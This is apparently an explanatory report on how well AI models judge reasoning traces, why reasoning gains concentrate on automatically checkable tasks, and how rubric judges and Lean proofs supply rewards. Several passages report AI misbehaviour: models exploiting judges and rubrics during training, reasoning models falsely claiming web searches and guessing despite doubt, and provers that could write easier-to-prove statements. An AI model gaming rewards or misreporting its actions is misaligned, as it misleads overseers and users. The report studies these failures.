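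Models also struggle to find errors in records of AI agents' work, which include actions and their results as well as reasoning. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six judges on failed attempts to fix software. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the exact step with the first mistake in 27% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 7%. On command-line tasks, the best judge, GPT-5.5, reached 32%. A run can have many steps, so these rates are far better than chance, but they are too low to rely on. On another set of failed runs, in *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 found the decisive mistake 45% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found it about half the time. *CatchBench* cut every step to 1,500 characters, which may have hidden some of the evidence.

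Judges do better when they only have to recognize that a trace went wrong. Wang and colleagues had four open models jointly review 1,920 traces that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super wrote for AIME 2026 problems, averaging about 13,000 tokens each. The judges found at least one fault in 97% of the traces with wrong answers and in 33% of those with right answers. Some of the faults they found in traces with right answers may be real, and they may have noticed wrong answers by solving the problems themselves.

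The descriptions of the faults were useful. Nemotron's accuracy on the flagged problems rose from 57.6% to 71.2% when it tried again knowing only which steps were suspect, and to 76.2% when it was given a description of each fault and its severity. Some descriptions included the correct value, so part of the last 5-point gain may come from the judges solving the problems themselves. Trying again without feedback might also have raised accuracy, but this was not tested.

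### Finding errors in one's own trace

R1's DeltaBench score was 36% lower on its own traces than on other models' traces. QwQ and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also did worse on their own. He et al. interpret this as a weakness in self-critique, but R1's traces may just be harder to judge. Only 3% of the errors in R1's traces were calculation errors, the easiest kind to spot, compared with 18% for QwQ. Comparing several judges on the same R1 traces would show whether R1 is especially bad at judging its own.

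Knowing who wrote an answer made almost no difference in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026). Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers to factual questions when it judged them immediately after writing them, and 61.7% when it judged them as if they came from someone else.

Models also judge their own work when they stop to reconsider a step in their reasoning. He et al. found that about 68% of these reflections didn't help lead to the right answer. The sample included traces with wrong answers, in which hardly any reflection could count as useful, so this figure may understate how useful reflection is.

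Reflection is more common after errors than after correct work. In *QFFT, Question-Free Fine-Tuning for Adaptive Reasoning* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs was given partial solutions to continue, and it reflected after 71% of the flawed ones and 43% of the correct ones. Counting each reflection as a flagged error gives a balanced accuracy of 64%. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) links the ability to detect planted errors to a direction in a model's activations, and reports that models can correct such errors in their final answers.

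Reasoning models still don't reliably recover from their own errors. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), accuracy was 40% lower when the first step was wrong, though harder problems may cause both bad first steps and wrong answers. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that failed attempts continue to influence a model's reasoning after it abandons them. In *First Try Matters* (2025), training on traces with more reflection raised accuracy by making a model's first answer right more often, not by helping it correct wrong answers.

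### Does seeing the trace help a judge?

A trace gives a judge more evidence about an answer, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Tu and colleagues tested this by showing judges either an answer alone or the answer with its trace. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 500 questions from each of several datasets. It got only 23.2% right on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The table shows how the judges' verdicts on those answers changed when they also saw the trace. The rates are calculated from the published shares of all answers.

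| Judge | False acceptances | False rejections | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 67% → 55% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 79% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 73% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 81% → 74% |

Seeing the traces led Qwen3-8B to accept most of the wrong answers and made Claude much stricter. Claude's raw agreement with the correct verdicts rose from 76% to 84%, which Tu and colleagues count as a better use of the evidence. But most of the answers were wrong, so raw agreement favors a strict judge. By balanced accuracy, only DeepSeek-V3.1 gained from seeing the trace.

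On GSM8K, raw agreement is misleading in the opposite direction. Qwen3-8B had answered 94% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepts nearly every answer gets high agreement. When Qwen3-8B was the judge, seeing the traces raised its agreement from 75% to 95% because it then accepted 99% of the answers.

The effect also depends on which model wrote the answers and traces. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both, every judge, including the stronger ones, accepted more answers after seeing the traces.

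To find out what made a trace persuasive, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as one giving the length of Earth's orbit. Most judges became more likely to reject the answer. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% when the statements came at the start of the trace, and to 39% when they came at the end. The judges were reacting at least partly to how smoothly the trace read.

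The judges in this study gave their verdicts without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to judges that examine a trace at length. But *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) found that text that merely looks like reasoning can sway reasoning models too. Warnings and similar prompts improved accuracy by up to 10% on factual tasks but helped little on subjective ones.

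Hiding the trace may therefore be better when the finished solution contains the whole argument. Heimdall's training removed the traces, and Aletheia reports that its model noticed more flaws without them. But if the final response is only a number, the trace may be the only place to look for bad reasoning.

### Counting only sound reasoning

Finding errors in traces also matters for measuring what reasoning training does. A common measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of *K* attempts reaches the right answer. When *K* is large, luck can account for much of the score. Random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given AIME problem right at least once in 1,024 tries.

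Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem. Four reach the right answer, but only one of those has sound reasoning. For four attempts drawn at random from the 16, the two measures are:

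Pass@4 = 1 − C(12, 4) / C(16, 4) = 73%

CoT-Pass@4 = 1 − C(15, 4) / C(16, 4) = 25%

Here C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from *n*.

The choice of measure affects a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that, with enough attempts, models without this training catch up with trained ones on Pass@K, and concluded that training only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on final answers. On CoT-Pass@K, however, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. Its lead was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and it showed no gain on a set with many physics questions.

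Training that rewards only the final answer can improve reasoning because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Suppose half of a model's attempts are sound, and that 90% of the sound attempts and 30% of the unsound ones get the right answer. With the advantage formula used to train R1-Zero, sound attempts get an average advantage of +0.61 and unsound ones −0.61. Wen and colleagues prove that the average is always positive for sound attempts and negative for unsound ones if sound reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer and the group of attempts is large enough.

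An unsound attempt that reaches the right answer still gets +0.82, the same as a sound one. If nearly every attempt at an easy problem reaches the right answer, training does little to favor the sound ones. This fits what Wen and colleagues saw in their own training run. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. On harder questions, the share of right answers also rose faster than the share of right answers with sound reasoning.

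These results depend on an 8-billion-parameter judge model trained on R1's outputs. Wen and colleagues had it check each trace several times and confirmed some of its verdicts by hand. But it had to find flawed reasoning behind right answers, which even much stronger judges often miss. If it was also more likely to accept reasoning written in the trained model's style, it would have exaggerated the gap between the two models.

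Models that write sounder reasoning aren't necessarily better judges, either. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to critique each step as it reasons. After supervised training, the model caught only 11.4% of its own errors. Reinforcement learning raised that share modestly when it rewarded only right answers and the required format, and substantially when it also rewarded accurate critiques.

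## Why are the gains largest where answers can be checked automatically?

The usual explanation is that programs can check answers in mathematics, code and puzzles, so developers can easily reward a model for getting them right. This accounts for much of the pattern, but long reasoning has helped much less with short-answer questions about images, which programs can also check. Models have also improved quickly at freelance work that people have to judge. The models' own judging has improved mainly where it uses the same skills as solving, and often by less than their solving has.

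### The argument

The explanation has four steps:

1. Reinforcement learning needs a reward cheap and reliable enough to score a huge number of attempts.
2. Mathematics, code and formal puzzles supply one, because a program can compare answers or run tests.
3. Models therefore improve most at solving problems of these kinds.
4. Judging improves too, where it uses the same skills as solving.

The time it takes to score a response matters because training needs so many attempts. Training R1-Zero involved scoring about 5.3 million responses. At ten minutes per response, an expert would need more than 400 working years to grade them all.

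In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei, who had worked on o1 at OpenAI, proposed the rule that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers verifiability the best predictor of what AI can learn to do well.

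Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. The table applies them to two very different tasks:

| Property | Competition problem with a known answer | Research paper |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | Yes | Only partly |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, a careful review can take days |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes | No, few people are qualified |
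| The check closely tracks quality | Mostly, but it ignores bad reasoning | Often not |
| Solutions can be ranked | Only as right or wrong, though averages over many problems vary smoothly | Roughly |

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how unreliable peer review can be as a check on research. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

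There is also some direct evidence that clear rewards matter. Zhao and colleagues used PlanningBench problems for reinforcement learning and found that those with a definite best plan gave clearer rewards and steadier training than those with many acceptable plans.

### Objections to Wei's rule

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved them. But Wei also points out that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. This leaves few such benchmarks for comparison, so some of the apparent difference in progress may arise because researchers measure what they can easily score.

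Another objection is that a task can look easier to check than it is. Wei's example of an easily checked task is building a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years, although anyone can quickly see whether the site works. A visitor can see that the photos load, but not whether the site leaks private messages or would fail with a million users. A model trained to pass tests learns what those tests cover. Alperen Keles, whose writing on the subject Wei recommends, argues that machines check only the facts that people choose to specify, and doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system.

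It also matters whether the check is still available after training. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests, from problems that a program can check only with an answer key. Competition mathematics is usually the second kind. The key makes training possible, but someone who uses the trained model on a new problem has no key. So even in mathematics, the argument depends on skills carrying over from the training problems to new ones.

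Wei's rule is about solving, but it can apply to judging if verdicts have reliable labels. Heimdall's labels came from comparing final answers, which cost almost nothing, while DeepSeek had to pay experts to score proofs before it could train its verifier. Under this rule, models should learn to judge answers sooner than they learn to judge arguments, which fits most of the evidence so far. Some tasks are hard to learn either to solve or to judge. Wei's examples include a new diet, which is quick to propose but takes years to test.

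### Gains across kinds of task

If the argument is right, long reasoning should help most on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Early results partly supported this. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported that people strongly preferred o1-preview's responses to GPT-4o's in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not in some language tasks, such as personal writing.

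*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, made a broader comparison of reasoning models with their non-thinking counterparts, often the same models with thinking turned off. The questions were new enough that most of the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The table combines the report's findings with OpenAI's.

| Kind of task | Can a program check the result? | Effect of reasoning |
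|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and puzzles | Yes | Large gains |
| Explicit instructions, such as a banned word | Yes | Mixed, and some models got worse |
| Questions about images | Yes | Little gain |
| Personal writing | No | No clear preference for the reasoning model |

The two middle rows count against the simplest version of the argument. All the FlagEval questions had answers that a program could check, or that a model could check against a reference, yet thinking gave consistent gains only on hard problems and puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4 and the DeepSeek models did worse with thinking on following instructions, and more of the reasoning models struggled in conversations with several turns. The test was fairly small, with 41 college questions and 31 puzzles from one newspaper game, for example, so it is better evidence about broad patterns than about particular models.

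Newer models still gain less from reasoning on images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. For example, models had to count how many of the front coffee mugs in an image had no steam rising from them, or name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try, but averaged only about 86% when they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbols.

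The team kept only seed questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed, so the exam may overrepresent known weaknesses such as counting objects in a picture, which could inflate the share of visual errors. This filter is less likely to explain why extra reasoning helped less on images, since it was also applied to the text questions.

A likely reason is that reasoning in text can't recover a visual detail the model missed. If it misreads a neon sign in an image, it can generate thousands of tokens of reasoning about the wrong letters. Extra reasoning also did little to help models recall facts. Mathematics is different because the problem usually contains everything needed to work out the answer.

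Tools for inspecting images don't fully solve this. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models could use code and image tools to answer questions about scientific images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same (60% versus 59%). The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 103 of 161 tasks right on all three attempts.

Some visual mistakes also recur across models and repeated attempts. In one question from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times that two more white books would not fit on a library shelf, although the shelf had gaps for them. Elorian, which develops its own models, chose this example to illustrate the benchmark, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

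An automatic check therefore seems to help most when a model can also get closer to the answer by writing more text. Developers may also have trained less on visual questions, and these comparisons can't separate the two explanations.

### Does judging improve along with solving?

The fourth step of the argument fits much of the evidence on trained judges. J1, for example, became much better at judging solutions to MATH problems but hardly any better at predicting which chatbot responses people prefer. However, generating and judging don't always improve equally, even when they share skills. Google's gold-medal model wrote far better olympiad proofs than o3 but graded proofs only about as well as o3 did.

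Judging without an answer key still seems difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest tests of leading models by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The tests included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff saw no use in any of the new AI evaluations that the models designed. These results show that the models still trail people at such tasks, but not whether they have improved.

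Rewards for final answers can also leave a model with little reason to judge its own work honestly. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, so training favors guessing over admitting uncertainty. The *FlagEval Findings Report* describes behavior that fits this incentive. Reasoning models often expressed clear doubt in their chains of thought and then gave a definite answer, and some claimed to have searched the web when they had no access to it. The report did not test whether the reward caused either behavior, but a reward that checks only the answer doesn't discourage either one.

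### Is there a growing chasm?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results and so miss much of what research requires.

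Their main evidence is a study by Kirgis and colleagues, which Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on. The team gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

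The agents seem to have struggled more with fixing faults in their research than with finding them. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and in dozens of rounds the reviews never recommended acceptance. These reviews raised many of the same problems that the human authors raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing the research, and they stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent.

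This is only weak evidence that the AI reviewers had good judgement, though. The study did not have them review any good papers, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have been right each time. It also covered only two research questions, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer among the strongest models, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when the team repeated one experiment with it.

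*Into the Unknown* (2026) tested more agents on a similar task. Nine agents wrote 135 follow-ups to scientific papers, and none met all three of the benchmark's conditions. On average, each follow-up took about 14 hours to produce but only 28 minutes to evaluate, because scientists had already narrowed the research question and verified a list of criteria. Research can therefore be quick to check, but only after experts have decided what counts as a good result.

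These studies show a large gap in 2026, but not that it is growing, because neither compares the same tasks over time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers some evidence of growth. It uses data from OpenAI and Google on the real work AI does inside the companies, and compares how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

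But real work and benchmark tasks differ in more than how easy they are to check. Real work may come with unclear instructions or depend on knowledge that only the staff have. The benchmark figures are also extrapolations, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation method.

### Rapid gains on freelance work

The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that AI agents have also improved on tasks without automatic checks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on real paid freelance projects and had people judge whether each result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

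The rise is real progress, but an all-or-nothing score can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a project must meet 20 requirements to be acceptable, and errors on them are independent. A model that meets each one 83% of the time will succeed on about 2.5% of projects. At 96%, it will succeed on about 44%. PlanningBench showed the same effect, since GPT-5.4 met most requirements but often missed at least one.

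There are at least three possible explanations for the gain:

- **Transfer.** Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over. Zhao and colleagues found that training on their planning problems also improved scores on unseen travel-planning tests and on broader tests of following instructions. Much freelance work can also be done through code, for example by writing a script that produces a chart or a spreadsheet.
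- **Better rewards.** Developers may now be able to score work that they once couldn't. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) has agents turn files such as engineering drawings and medical scans into reports, slides and spreadsheets. Experts wrote about 70 weighted criteria for each task, and a model, GPT-6 Luna, judges whether the work meets them. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score, meeting 57% of the harder criteria by weight. A developer could use criteria like these as a training reward.
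- **Agent skills.** A freelance project can fail because a file won't open or part of the order is missing. Models may have become better at using tools, keeping track of a long task and testing their work before they submit it. Programs can check many of these things, even if only a person can judge the design.

We can't determine from the published scores how much each one contributed. A useful experiment would be to train two copies of the same model, one with rewards only for mathematics and code and the other with rewards based on expert criteria as well, and compare their scores on the index.

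The rise is also consistent with the argument for a chasm. In a freelance project, the client describes what they want and can often recognize good work when they see it. In open-ended research, choosing the goal is part of the job, and even experts disagree about the result. Models could improve rapidly at freelance projects while remaining poor at open-ended research, so dividing tasks into "verifiable" and "open-ended" is probably too simple.

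### Judges and rubrics as rewards

When no program can check a response, a developer can have a model judge it during training. The judge may give an overall score or apply a rubric, which lists criteria and the points for each. A rubric for a summary of a medicine leaflet might give 3 points for stating the correct maximum dose, 2 for naming the main side effect and 1 for using plain language. The reward is the points earned divided by 6.

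This makes a vague task easier to score, but the model can exploit it. For example, a summary could list two different maximum doses, one of them correct. A judge that looks only for the correct figure might award all 6 points, even though a patient couldn't safely use the summary. Adding a criterion about contradictions would fix this case, but someone has to think of it. Keles's objection to software tests applies here too.

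Experiments have found this kind of exploitation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, models trained against non-reasoning judges earned steadily higher rewards from those judges, but a stronger, separate judge eventually began to score them lower.

Reasoning judges were harder to exploit. They can be trained on verdicts with known labels, then used to reward answers to tasks that can't be checked automatically. But models still exploited the better judges, both in this study and in the rubric experiments with medical and science questions.

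For open-ended tasks, the judge's quality therefore limits how much this kind of training can improve a model. In mathematics, a model can become a better solver even if no model gets better at judging, because its answers can be checked against known ones.

### How formal proof makes mathematics checkable

Proofs used to be harder to check automatically, because a proof in ordinary language needs a person or a model to judge it. DeepSeek responded by training a better judge. Another approach is to write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step.

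Someone writing in ordinary language might say that the sum of two even numbers is obviously even because 2*k* + 2*m* is even. In Lean, a number is even if it is twice some whole number, so a proof has to supply that number, *k* + *m*, and derive 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*) from the rules of arithmetic. Lean's tools can find routine steps automatically, but they must still give the kernel a complete derivation. If the proof supplies *k* + *m* + 1 instead, the kernel rejects it.

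The kernel rejects any proof with a gap, whereas models grading ordinary proofs sometimes let gaps pass or silently fill them. It is also fast and gives the same result every time, and other programs can recheck the proof in case the kernel has a bug. By Wei's standards it is an excellent source of rewards, except that it gives no credit for a nearly complete proof.

Models can now use this approach for research mathematics. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version existed the next day, whereas formalizing a long proof by hand has often taken people months or years. OpenAI published both on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Kelly and colleagues also mention a reported Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

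GPT-5.2 Pro accepted many flawed university proofs. A model that judges ordinary mathematical writing this poorly could still produce a reliable Lean proof, because the kernel would reject its mistakes. This is one reason solving can advance faster than judging in mathematics.

Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Lean's conventions can be surprising: its natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that some natural number equals itself minus one, because 0 − 1 = 0. The proof is valid, but most people would have meant something else by the statement. A statement can also contain contradictory assumptions, such as that a number is both above 5 and below 3. Any conclusion about that number is then provable, because no such number exists.

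A reviewer of a Lean proof can skip the argument but has to read the theorem, the definitions it uses and any extra axioms. For a famous conjecture, this is usually far less work than checking the whole proof. For local smoothing, the reviewer has to confirm that the formal definitions of waves and their size match the ones mathematicians use. There is more to check if a model has invented new definitions, since an error in any of them could change what the theorem means.

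A model can help check a formal statement by translating it back into ordinary language or testing it on simple cases. But deciding whether two statements mean the same thing is again a judgement that the kernel can't check. The risk of a mismatch is greater in training if a model is rewarded for proving statements it formalized itself, because it could then get more reward by writing statements that are easier to prove than the intended ones.
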